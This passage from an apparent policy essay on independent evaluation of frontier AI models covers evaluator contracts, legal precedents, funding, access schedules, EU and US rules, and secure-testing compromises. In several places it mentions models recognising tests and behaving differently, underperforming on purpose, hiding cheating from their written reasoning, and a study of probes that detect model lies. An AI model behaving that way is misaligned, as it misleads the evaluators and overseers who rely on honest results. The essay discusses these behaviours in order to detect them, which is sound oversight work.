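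This method has a weakness because it requires the developer's signature. If negotiations start after the client has chosen the evaluator, the developer can refuse to sign unless it gets the right to edit the report, which would restore much of its old influence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their terms privately, case by case. A buyer could avoid this by attaching a standard access agreement to its invitation to bid and requiring the winner to sign it. A regulator could also publish a standard agreement and use its statutory powers if a developer refused to sign.

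### Why a regulator has more leverage than a buyer

A developer that refuses a buyer's terms risks losing one sale. If it accepts the terms and later breaks them, the buyer can sue but may struggle to prove a loss, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. A more useful clause would make final payment conditional on a completed evaluation. The buyer could then withhold payment without proving a loss, and the developer would have a reason to avoid delays.

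The European Commission has much greater powers than a buyer. Its July 2026 regulation lets it order a developer to give access by a deadline, and the order binds the developer even if an appointed expert does the testing. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas a sale to a hospital group might be worth €3 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

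A very large buyer can sometimes come close to this. A defence ministry spending hundreds of millions on AI could probably get terms that no hospital could, and several smaller buyers could jointly demand the same access clause. But a developer can still turn away any buyer whose demands it finds too burdensome, while it can avoid the AI Act only by staying out of the European market.

### How a direct contract can limit liability

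A construction client that wants to be able to claim against a nominated subcontractor often asks for a collateral warranty. This is a contract in which the subcontractor makes promises directly to the client, in addition to its agreement with the contractor.

Gould illustrates the value of a direct contract with *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951). Detel told the pier's owner that its paint would prevent rust for seven to ten years. The owner relied on this and instructed its contractor to buy the paint, which failed completely. The contractor had made no promises about the paint, and the contract of sale was between the contractor and Detel. The owner still recovered its losses from Detel, because Detel's assurance counted as a contract in its own right.

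A warranty can also work against the client. In the early 1980s, English and Scottish law seemed to allow clients to sue subcontractors for negligence without a contract between them. In *Junior Books v Veitchi*, the House of Lords let a factory owner sue the flooring specialist it had nominated over a cracked floor, because their relationship was almost as close as a contractual one. Later courts found reasons not to follow the decision.

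In *Greater Nottingham Co-operative Society v Cementation Piling* (1988), the Court of Appeal considered a claim against a nominated piling firm that had damaged a neighbouring building by handling its drilling equipment carelessly. Work stopped while the parties found another way to build the foundations, and the client sued the firm for the extra cost and delay.

The client's direct contract with the firm required reasonable care in design and in the choice of materials, but did not cover how the firm carried out the work. The court held that the two sides had had the chance to define the firm's responsibilities to the client and had left this one out, so it would not use the law of negligence to fill the gap for purely financial losses. After *Junior Books*, the client might have had a better case without a direct contract.

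The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Panatown* in 2000. English law sometimes lets a building's original client recover a later owner's losses. Gould explains that this exception did not apply in *Panatown* because a collateral warranty already allowed a direct claim against the contractor.

An AI evaluator may owe its client somewhat more than a builder does. Estates Gazette's *Robinson v PE Jones (Contractors) Ltd* summarises an appeal in which a homeowner failed to hold a housebuilder to duties beyond those in their contract. The court contrasted this with a professional relationship, in which someone pays for advice or reports and then acts on them, much as an evaluator's client does. But an evaluator can limit its liability by contract, and a client that agreed only to "accurate reporting of test results" might have trouble claiming for badly chosen tests. The contract should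 therefore cover the choice of tests, the version of the model tested, the security of the developer's data and the wording of the conclusions.

The size of the liability is also hard to settle. Suppose an evaluator earns £300,000 for clearing a system that then costs a hospital £20 million. A small non-profit could not pay that, and if it faced such claims it might refuse the work or fill its reports with so many caveats that nobody could use them. But with no liability, it would lose little by being careless. Capping liability at the amount of the evaluator's insurance, perhaps £3 million, seems a fair compromise, provided the cap does not protect an evaluator that deliberately leaks data or invents results.

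A direct contract does not settle what the evaluator owes the developer. If the evaluator carelessly reports that a model leaks patients' records when it does not, the developer may lose sales but cannot sue under a contract it never signed. It could sue for negligence, but the outcome would be uncertain. A three-party agreement could give the developer a limited right to sue if the evaluator leaks confidential information or refuses to correct factual errors. That right must not cover honest opinions, or developers could influence reports by threatening to sue.

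### Skilled person reviews in British finance

Under section 166, a regulator can obtain a report by requiring the firm to appoint a skilled person whom the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013 it has also been able to appoint the skilled person itself. These two routes correspond closely to the nominated subcontractor and the direct contractor in construction.

| | The firm appoints | The FCA appoints |
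|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The firm, subject to FCA approval; or the FCA nominates someone or offers a shortlist | The FCA, sometimes after a tender |
| Who signs the contract | The firm | The FCA |
| Who sets the scope | The FCA | The FCA |
| Who receives the report | Normally the FCA, through the firm, after the firm has had a chance to comment | The FCA directly |
| Who pays in the end | The firm | The firm, through a fee |

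The FCA seldom contracts directly. According to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it appointed the skilled person in five of the 31 reviews it ordered that year. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records eight more between April and June 2026, none with a direct appointment. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also contracted directly for none of the nine reviews it ordered in the third quarter of 2025/26, according to the Bank. The Bank's *PRA s166 reports commissioned in Q1 2026/27* lists one direct contract among four reviews in the quarter to 31 May 2026.

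These numbers slightly weaken the case for the direct contract, because two experienced regulators are free to use it and usually don't. One likely reason is that they would have to run a tender and manage a supplier. Another is that the FCA can get much of what it wants without a direct contract, by dictating important terms of the firm's contract.

The FCA Handbook's *SUP 5.5 Duties of firms* (2016) sets out those terms. The firm must release the skilled person from any duty of confidentiality that would stop them from talking to the FCA. The FCA can ask for working papers and for any draft the firm has seen. In effect, the FCA gets a collateral warranty, because it can enforce these provisions although it is not a party to the contract, and the firm cannot change them without its consent. A skilled person could not, for example, refuse to cooperate with the FCA because the firm had not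 paid its bill.

A developer-signed contract with compulsory terms like these would be much better than present AI practice, and a regulator with few staff might reasonably start there. But the evaluator would still have a commercial reason to please the developer, especially if the developer could choose among approved evaluators. The published figures are not enough to establish whether skilled persons write tougher reports when the FCA appoints them.

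The 19 reviews that the FCA completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million on average. The FCA's *FOI2026_01509* (2026), an answer to a freedom of information request, lists one directly contracted review of an insurance intermediary at £257,940 and two firm-contracted reviews of insurers at £366,844 together. The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. Three small reviews are too few to show whether direct contracting is cheaper.

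Direct contracting can be quick. Contracts Finder (2026), the British government's register of public contracts, lists a three-month section 166 contract worth £265,807.50. Bids closed on 1 December 2025, and work was due to start six weeks later, on 12 January. The buyer used a framework agreement, so the possible suppliers had already accepted general terms.

The firm pays in either case, so a regulator that appoints the reviewer is spending the firm's money. Soon after the power came in, the law firm HSF Kramer complained in *Further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013) that the FCA's guidance gave little explicit reassurance that the regulator would control costs when it appointed someone directly. AI developers could fairly make the same complaint. A regulator could answer it by seeking competitive bids, setting a maximum fee and publishing an explanation whenever the final bill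 exceeded the estimate.

Britain has recently extended this system to some of the companies that develop or host AI models. The Treasury can designate an important supplier to the financial system as a "critical third party", which puts it under the financial regulators' oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July 2026. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that there were nine by November. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

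The FCA can order a skilled person review of these suppliers. Under the FCA Handbook's *CTPS 13.4 Appointment and reporting process* (2025), a skilled person appointed by the supplier should send each draft to the FCA and the supplier at the same time, which improves on the older guidance. But oversight covers only the resilience of the services these suppliers provide to British finance. The FCA could probably commission a review of how a cloud company would recover from an outage, but not a test of whether its latest model could help someone make a biological weapon.

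### Environmental reviews in the United States

American federal agencies have long used a version of nomination for environmental reviews. Before an agency approves a major project such as a pipeline, it normally has to study the project's environmental effects. Under government-wide rules from 1978, any contractor that prepared a full environmental impact statement had to be chosen by the agency and had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. Often, the company that wanted the permit paid the contractor, but the contractor took its instructions from the agency. The company, the agency and the contractor often signed a memorandum setting out their roles.

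The Keystone XL oil pipeline showed how much influence an applicant could keep under this system. TransCanada, the pipeline company, invited bids from environmental consultants, and the State Department chose one of the bidders, Cardno Entrix. Critics objected that the firm had worked with TransCanada before. In 2012 the department's inspector general found no improper influence on the choice, but recommended that the department take more control over selection and reduce the applicant's role. A regulator that chooses an AI evaluator should therefore also run the search for candidates.

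Congress loosened the rules in 2023 to help speed up permits. Agencies must now let project sponsors prepare these studies themselves under agency supervision, but the agency must still evaluate each study independently and take responsibility for it. The government-wide rules ended in 2025, and each agency now follows its own procedures. An agency may still choose the contractor, but sponsors have an alternative. AI developers would probably press for a similar alternative if evaluations began to delay releases.

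### Independent verification in software procurement

Public buyers of complicated software often hire a second firm to check the developer's work, a practice called independent verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the software meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. IEEE 1012, the main engineering standard for this work, distinguishes three kinds of independence. The checkers should not have worked on the software, they should decide for themselves what to examine, and the developer should not control their budget.

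This is the closest precedent for a buyer-led AI evaluation. The buyer has separate contracts with the developer and the checker, and the developer's contract needs a clause giving the checker access to code, test results and staff. The checker can also be a separate part of the buyer's own organisation, as in the dedicated programme NASA has had since the 1990s.

The practice also deals well with the buyer's conflict of interest. American states build computer systems for benefits such as Medicaid, largely with federal money. If a project runs into serious trouble, the federal government can require independent verification. The checker normally has to be independent of the state, and it must send its findings to the state and the federal agency at the same time. State officials therefore cannot withhold a bad report from the agency until the system is running. A hospital buying an AI system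 could similarly have the evaluator report to its board, or to a public body that helped fund the purchase.

An independent warning does not help if nobody acts on it. An outside firm, Maximus, checked the quality of work on Oregon's health insurance website and repeatedly reported serious risks. The site still failed at its launch in October 2013, and the state later moved to the federal website. A buyer's contract with an AI developer could require a senior official to approve in writing any decision to go live with a serious finding unresolved.

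### Where the evaluator's fee comes from

A direct contract settles who pays the evaluator, but that party could get the money from several sources. Computing power and access are a separate cost, which either side could bear.

| Source of the fee | Who decides what the evaluator earns | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own budget | The client | The evaluator needs the client's goodwill, and the client may cut its budget |
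| Levy on all developers | The regulator or legislature | Developers can lobby for a lower levy, but not for a lower payment to one evaluator |
| Recovery from the developer | The client, which then bills the developer | The developer can dispute bills, and the client has little reason to economise |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | The fund needs continued contributions, and contributors may influence its managers |

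Paying the evaluator from the client's budget is simplest and gives the client a reason to watch costs. This would work for a government department but not for a small hospital, which might spend more on the evaluation than on the software. If an agency depends on yearly funding, its evaluation budget may also shrink just after the agency embarrasses a powerful company.

Under a levy, every developer pays according to its size, whether or not the regulator evaluates it that year. An unfavourable report does not raise the developer's bill, so the developer cannot portray the bill as a punishment. British financial regulators are working out how to charge critical third parties, such as cloud providers, for the cost of overseeing them. They are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

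Under section 166, the regulator recovers the cost of a review from the company reviewed. Charging the AI developer in the same way puts the cost on the company whose conduct caused concern, which seems fair if the regulator has good grounds. For routine evaluations a levy is better, because a regulator that must bill a company £2.5 million may hesitate to order a review. The regulator should pay the evaluator on time and recover the money afterwards, so that a dispute over the bill does not leave the evaluator short of cash.

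The pooled fund that Tech Policy Press proposes would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal assumes spending of $19–100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10–50 million. At November 2026 exchange rates, each contribution would pay for three to fifteen reviews at the average section 166 price.

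An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Under the proposal, the industry's Frontier Model Forum would start the fund and supply the first money. A voluntary fund is quicker to set up than a levy, but contributors could leave if they disliked the results. A law making contributions compulsory would prevent that, but the fund would then differ little from a levy.

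*Frontier AI Auditing* adds insurers to the list of possible payers. An insurer that covers a developer's losses has good reason to pay for an accurate evaluation, because it wants to know the real risk. However, it might not pay for tests of harms that no policy covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends no particular payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

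Vannutelli found an improvement in Italy when auditors were drawn by lot, even though municipalities still paid them. This suggests that letting an AI developer choose its evaluator is a bigger problem than letting it fund the evaluation. The developer could probably fund its own evaluation without much harm if the client chose the evaluator, set the fee in advance and paid it regardless of what the report concluded.

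## What the developer would have to provide

If a law or contract only obliges a developer to give an evaluator "reasonable assistance", the two will have to argue about what is reasonable, probably when the evaluator is already waiting to start. Construction contracts avoid many such arguments by itemizing the "attendance", or support, that a main contractor must give a subcontractor. A regulator could attach a similar schedule to its order, or a buyer to its purchase contract. The developer would find it hard to dispute a listed item, and would still owe anything else the evaluation reasonably required.

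The division into general and special attendance works for AI too, but an AI schedule also has to cover how each item will be protected. On a building site, special attendance gets its own line because it costs money, whereas some of the most sensitive items in AI cost the developer very little to supply. A model's weights, for example, are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Copying them is cheap, but if a copy leaks, the developer can never get it back.

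### General attendance

General attendance would cover what the developer already has for its own staff or customers and can share with little preparation. For tests of a model, *Frontier AI Auditing* sets the minimum at black-box access through an API with generous rate limits. It also recommends that auditors get enough computing power, suitable tools and technical support.

| Item | What it lets the evaluator find out | Risk to the developer |
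|---|---|---|
| A personal account for each tester | How the product behaves for ordinary users | A thief could use a stolen login |
| Documentation | The model's settings, what it should refuse, and its known weaknesses | A list of known weaknesses would help an attacker |
| Working API access | How the model responds to thousands of test inputs | Heavy use takes computing capacity away from customers |
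| A technical contact | Whether an odd result is a real finding or a broken tool | Engineers lose time and may reveal more than they meant to |
| Desks and secure machines at the developer's office | What is in material that the developer will not let out of the building | Visitors may see or overhear unrelated projects |

Small gaps in the documentation can spoil a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that repeating a developer's test can require the exact prompts and scoring rules. Results may also change with settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. If a developer reports 40 per cent on a hacking test and the evaluator gets 55 per cent, the evaluator needs these details before it can call the developer's figure wrong.

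A technical contact can also influence the evaluation without meaning to. If the contact says a strange result is probably a bug, the evaluator may drop a lead that deserved another day's work. Putting questions and answers in writing, with a copy to the client, would at least leave a record.

### Special attendance for testing the model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes the models safer but their abilities harder to measure. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 difficult questions about dangerous viruses, and the model refuses 70 and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Its score of 24 per cent mostly reflects the refusals. Someone who found a way round them might get far more correct answers.

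A version with few or no refusals, which developers often call "helpful-only", gives a better idea of the worst case. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers such versions necessary for estimating the upper limit of a model's risks. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a version with limited safety training may help some assessments, but expects the evaluator to offer sufficient security guarantees. This caution is understandable, because anyone who stole the evaluator's login could ask this version for help with a weapon. But an evaluator with only the refusing version may not be able to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to show it.

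The evaluator also needs the version that customers will use, with every safeguard switched on, to test how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Sharing this version is less risky for the developer, since the public will soon have it.

The raw chain of thought can reveal that a model noticed it was being tested, or that it considered cheating and left this out of its final answer. The evidence is imperfect because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour. Developers protect the raw chain of thought partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. They could offer a summary instead, but it might omit the evidence the evaluator needs.

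Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on a few hundred correct answers and then give it different questions of the same kind. A sudden large improvement might mean that the model had been performing below its ability. Fine-tuning also shows how easily somebody could remove the safeguards, which is especially important if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. Each experiment may create another model with weak safeguards, so the schedule should cover who stores these versions and when the developer deletes them.

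White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). An evaluator could look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. For most such work, the evaluator can run its analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the results, so it does not need its own copy of the weights. Detailed activations could still reveal a good deal about how the developer built the model, but they are less valuable to a thief than the weights.

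### Special attendance for checking the developer's practices

Training records include saved copies of the model from earlier stages, summaries of the training data, and logs of how the developer used its computers. With these, an evaluator can check whether the questions in a safety test were also in the training data, in which case the model may have passed by memorising the answers. It can also compare the computing power the developer says it used with the amount in the logs. A large difference might point to an undisclosed training run. But the records would also show a competitor much of how the model was made.

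Logs and incident reports show how safeguards perform in everyday use. For example, if a developer has a monitor meant to catch AI agents tampering with files, its logs should show how often the alarm went off and what the staff did next. The documentation alone cannot establish this because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, it describes the intended design.

The main risk of providing logs is to customers, whose private conversations may be in them. Even the AI Evaluator Forum letter exempts such data. The developer could remove personal details and provide a sample, but the evaluator should choose it, because the developer could otherwise leave out the worst days.

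Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as whether a team felt pressured to approve a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests talking to executives, board members and the people who run particular processes, and also lists casual conversations and sitting in on meetings. Interviews take up the developer's working time, and an offhand remark could end up in a report or a lawsuit. Having a company lawyer in the room would reduce that danger but probably make people less frank. A fair arrangement would let the lawyer brief employees beforehand on what is confidential, but not attend the interviews.

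Some claims are impractical to check, for example that the company has no other version of the model in use. For these, the evaluator can ask a senior manager to sign a statement. The signature doesn't prove the claim, but it makes a named person responsible if the claim turns out to be false.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

An evaluation is much less useful if the developer releases a different model from the one the evaluator tested. This can happen innocently, because developers often keep adjusting a model until launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a check for this in all but the most basic of its four audit levels.

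One method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the string. The evaluator watches the developer calculate the hash of the weights before testing and again at release, and compares the two. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the weights.

Matching hashes do not prove that customers get the same product. The developer may have changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or a filter, or may send some requests to a different model. Conversely, if the developer rounds the weights slightly to make the model cheaper to run, the hash changes even though the model may behave almost identically.

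The evaluator should therefore compare behaviour too. It could send the same 500 harmful requests to the tested version and, after release, to the public one. If the tested version complied with 10 of them and the public version complies with 35, the gap is too big to attribute to randomness in the model's answers. The developer would then have to explain what changed. The check adds little work for the developer, although it makes last-minute changes more awkward.

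A buyer would usually need only part of this list. A hospital group, for example, might need only general attendance, the version it will use, records of past errors and a way to check for later changes. It would have little reason to ask for the weights.

### What the European Commission can order

Article 2 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation is the closest thing in law to an attendance schedule for AI. It leaves the Commission to write a separate schedule for each evaluation.

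When the Commission formally requests access to a model, it must specify in its decision the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of that access, along with a deadline. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are legal certainty and proportionality. Developers then know what they have to prepare. But the Commission, as an outsider, may not know which internal tools it could ask for. It would be sensible to appoint the expert first and let them help write the decision, much as a construction client consults the lift installer before inviting bids.

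**Speed.** The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (the amount of text it can process in a given time). Suppose an evaluator sets 2,000 tasks, runs each one five times and uses 200,000 tokens per run, for a total of 2 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The tests would take about two weeks at 100,000 tokens a minute, but less than a day and a half at a million.

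Latency can change an evaluation's result. An AI agent that needs 500 steps to complete a task spends 17 minutes waiting if each response takes two seconds, and more than four hours if each takes 30 seconds. If the task has a three-hour limit, the slower connection makes the model look less capable than it is.

**Kinds of access.** The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission should not demand the weights merely to find out whether a model refuses certain requests. Otherwise its options are very broad:

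- access through an API
- internal access
- source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while using it

The last of these could allow an evaluator to pause an agent halfway through a task, alter its memory and see what it does next. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could probably also ask for fine-tuning or a version without refusals. Article 2 does not mention interviews or training records. The Commission has a separate power under the AI Act to request documents and information. This should cover most records, but written answers are a poor substitute for interviews.

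The Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees" and is not limited to these, so it could ask for a tool that no employee has yet, such as a special interface for studying activations. This goes somewhat further than the AI Evaluator Forum letter. Article 2 also has no exception for customers' data, although European data protection law would still apply.

**Constraints.** The developer must ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Clear examples would be a filter that blocked every question about viruses, or a system that automatically suspended the evaluator's account for suspicious behaviour. The word "other" probably extends the ban to contract terms, such as a clause forbidding the evaluator to try to break the safeguards. The word "materially" protects the developer from complaints about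 minor inconveniences.

The most harmful constraints may be ones the evaluator never notices. If a developer's system passes risky requests to a weaker model without telling the evaluator, the evaluator may conclude that the main model is harmless. In its decision, the Commission could require the developer to list every filter and routing rule that applies to the evaluator's accounts.

**Logging.** Developers commonly record what users send to their models. The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, which presumably includes access by an expert working on its behalf, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Switching off all logging would be dangerous, because the developer needs logs to notice a thief using the evaluator's login. The wording would allow the developer to keep recording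 connection times and data volumes but not the evaluator's questions or the model's answers.

**Completeness.** The developer must provide the access on time, "enabling the Commission to access all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. This wording describes the access that the Commission has requested, so a developer could argue that it owes nothing outside the Commission's decision, even though the wording resembles the open-ended duty that an AI schedule requires. The Commission could avoid this argument by including a general item in every decision for anything else the evaluation turns out to need.

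### Access under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the House of Representatives bill is less technical. Its list covers materials, records, personnel and systems but doesn't mention an API, source code or weights, though "systems" would presumably include the model. The word "personnel" gives reviewers a basis for interviews, which Article 2 does not provide.

The bill has separate access clauses for the annual compliance auditor and for the licensed verifier of a very large developer.

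| | EU, Article 2 | FRONTIER Act, annual auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the extent of access | The Commission's decision | What the audit reasonably requires | What assessment and monitoring reasonably require |
| Security rules the developer may impose | None mentioned; experts have their own duties of confidentiality and security | Limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing material; review on the premises; confidentiality | Reasonable rules, "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information |
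| Logging of the reviewer's work | The Commission may have it disabled | No rule in the access clause | No rule in the access clause |
| Reporting of limits on access | No rule in Article 2 | No specific duty, but the report must describe the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limits |

The European rules and the American bill differ most in who controls security. The European Commission checks an expert's security before appointing them, and the developer then has to open its systems. The American bill lets the developer set security conditions for access. This is safer when a reviewer is careless, but it also gives an uncooperative developer more ways to hinder a good reviewer.

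The auditor's clause is the weaker of the two American ones. The developer's security rules must serve one of several broad aims, such as cybersecurity or protecting trade secrets, but they do not have to be narrowly tailored. The developer could therefore be as strict about the minutes of a routine meeting as about the model weights. It could also make the auditor read 400 pages of records in its office without taking notes. If the developer later disputed a finding, the auditor would have to defend it from memory.

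The licensed verifier can object that a rule is broader than necessary. It also decides which limits on its access are material enough to report, and it might hesitate to report borderline cases because the developer can replace it.

### Fear of leaks and fear of being watched

Developers and evaluators hold very different positions on access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum necessary information, and to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter treats staff-level access as the starting point.

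Developers have good reasons to worry about their model's weights leaking. A thief with a copy could remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely. An evaluator with 20 employees is probably easier to break into than a company with a large security department, and the developer would suffer most of the loss. The FRONTIER Act would classify unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would generally have to report within 72 hours. A developer that is strict about weights may simply be taking its responsibility to protect them seriously.

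Trade secrets can leak without theft, because the same few evaluators work with several developers, and a tester who has seen one company's training methods may find it hard to forget them when advising another. The evaluation may also produce something dangerous, such as working code for a cyberattack. Privacy law restricts who can see some data, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. This could be a particular problem for a European evaluator at an American company.

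Evaluators have good reasons not to want the developer watching their tests. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, and the evaluator then needs new ones. If the questions spread to other companies, the test also becomes useless for comparing those companies' models.

A developer that watches an evaluator find 12 ways past a safeguard could also block only those 12 before the report comes out. It could then truthfully announce that it had fixed every problem in the report, even though the underlying weakness remained. Fast repairs are good for the public, so no contract should forbid them, but the evaluator should have time to test the repaired version with methods the developer hasn't seen.

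Employees may feel watched too. They are less likely to take a concern to the evaluator's office if they know that managers can see who has visited.

The principle of minimum necessary information is sensible for security, but it is difficult to apply when the developer decides what is necessary. Often neither the developer nor the evaluator knows at the start what information will be needed, as METR's investigation at OpenAI showed.

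In my view the word "access" hides two separate questions here.

The developer is mainly concerned with what leaves its systems, because weights and secrets can escape that way. The evaluator mainly needs to run tests without the developer watching or steering them, since either would distort the result. A developer can strictly control outgoing data without being able to read the evaluator's questions.

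### Compromises and what they cost in independence

**On-site review** keeps sensitive material in the developer's building, where the evaluator reads it, often on the developer's machines. The developer controls when the evaluator has access and can see which files the evaluator opens. Travel also takes time, and people who work in the same building for six weeks may become reluctant to embarrass each other. The client can reduce these problems by guaranteeing a minimum number of days and the right to take notes. A security officer could check the notes for trade secrets, but not for criticism.

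**Secure rooms** are isolated physical or digital spaces for handling confidential material. In mergers, companies call them clean rooms and use them to let a possible buyer examine a competitor's secrets before any deal is final. For AI, it would be useful to cap the amount of data that can leave the room. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the cap is one gigabyte a day, smuggling them out would take 1,000 days. One gigabyte can hold more than 100 million words of test results, so the cap would hardly affect honest work.

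How much independence the evaluator loses depends on who runs the room. A developer that runs it could watch the screens, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends environments that also prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests. A regulator could run the room itself, but it would then have to protect the weights.

Secure enclaves may eventually offer a better solution. These are protected areas of a computer chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. The evaluator could test the developer's model inside one without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions to the developer. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. As of January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

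**Vetted staff** can see material that the rest of the evaluator's organisation cannot. A clean team, another idea from mergers, handles confidential information but stays out of decisions where that information would create a conflict. For example, an evaluator could bar people who have seen one developer's training records from working for that developer's competitors for a year. If the developer did the vetting, it could effectively veto an evaluator by rejecting its only two experts on cyberattacks. The client or a government security agency should therefore do the vetting, using published criteria.

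**Escrowed logs** are records that a neutral third party holds and opens only under agreed conditions. The process could work as follows:

1. The system records each test session and encrypts the content.
2. An escrow agent, whom the client appoints, holds the key.
3. The developer sees only login times, locations and data volumes, and can cut a connection if these look suspicious.
4. If the developer suspects a leak, it asks the agent to open the records for particular hours and gives its reasons.
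5. The agent tells the evaluator and the client about every request, and deletes the records after a year.

This reduces the evaluator's independence only slightly, provided the developer cannot invent suspicions to read the tests. It slows the response to a real theft, so the developer needs the power to cut a connection immediately. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer keeps no secret copy. As a partial check, the evaluator could put a few invented facts into its questions and see whether the developer's later models reproduce them.

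*Frontier AI Auditing* also raises the possibility of having an AI system read material too sensitive to share and give the evaluator a summary or analysis. If the developer's own model wrote it, the evaluator would be relying on a product of the company it was assessing. A model from another company would be better, but the developer might not want a competitor's model reading its secrets.

### A sample schedule for a pre-release evaluation

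The schedule below is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A regulator has appointed an evaluator to spend six weeks testing an unreleased model. The evaluator will examine the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Day 1 is the first day of testing.

| Item | What the developer provides | Ready by | Safeguards for either side |
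|---|---|---|---|
| **General attendance** | | | |
| Accounts | One for each of six testers | 5 days before | Two-step login; accounts expire on day 45 |
| Documentation | Model settings, refusal policy, known weaknesses, and the prompts and scoring rules from the developer's own cyber tests | 10 days before | Known weaknesses stay on secure machines |
| API | 1 million tokens a minute; responses normally start within 2 seconds | 5 days before | Developer lists every filter and routing rule |
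| Technical contact | An engineer and a deputy, who reply within one working day | Day 1 | Written answers, copied to the regulator |
| Workspace | A lockable room with six desks and four secure machines | Day 1 | No developer cameras or screen recording |
| **Special attendance** | | | |
| Release version | The model with all planned safeguards | Day 1 | No changes during testing without notice |
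| Version without refusals | The same model with minimal safeguards | Day 1 | Secure room only; no internet connection |
| Reasoning text | Full text for both versions, without summaries | Day 1 | Stays on secure machines, except short extracts for the report |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 20 training runs on the evaluator's examples | Day 8 | Developer deletes the resulting models by day 60 |
| Activations | A tool to read and change them on the developer's servers | Day 8 | Weights stay on the servers; 1 GB a day may leave |
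| Training records | Data summary, list of training runs, and a search for test questions in the data | Day 8 | On-site reading, with notes allowed; evaluator runs the search |
| Logs | Six months of monitoring alerts and incident reports | Day 15 | Evaluator picks the sample; developer removes customers' details |
| Interviews | Ten employees of the evaluator's choice, one hour each | Days 15–30 | No managers or lawyers present; no names in the report |
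| Model matching | Hash of the weights, list of settings, and 30 days' access to the public version | Day 1 and release day | Evaluator watches both hash calculations |
| **Terms for every item** | | | |
| Session records | Encrypted records of all testing | Day 1 | Escrow agent holds the key; developer sees only times, locations and data volumes |
| Anything not listed | Whatever else the evaluation reasonably requires | 3 working days after a request | Evaluator reports every refusal or limit |

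## How much access, data and compute an evaluator needs, and who pays for it

An attendance schedule should specify quantities as well as items. API access is of little use if the evaluator can send only a few hundred questions a day, while access to all of a model's internals may be more than the evaluation requires. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an evaluator gains from each resource and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

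### Three resources and three audit tasks

In the study, a small neural network called a probe did the evaluator's job. The researchers trained it again and again with different amounts of three resources:

- access, meaning how far the probe could see into the model: first only the output, then how confident the model was, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output
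- data, meaning the number of queries and responses the probe could learn from
- compute, meaning the size of the probe, counted in parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns)

Compute here excludes the cost of running the developer's model. In a real evaluation, that cost depends mainly on the number of queries, which the study counts as data.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
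|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How large is the gap between the model's average results for two groups? | Does the reported answer really belong to the query the evaluator sent? | Is the model lying? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
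| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

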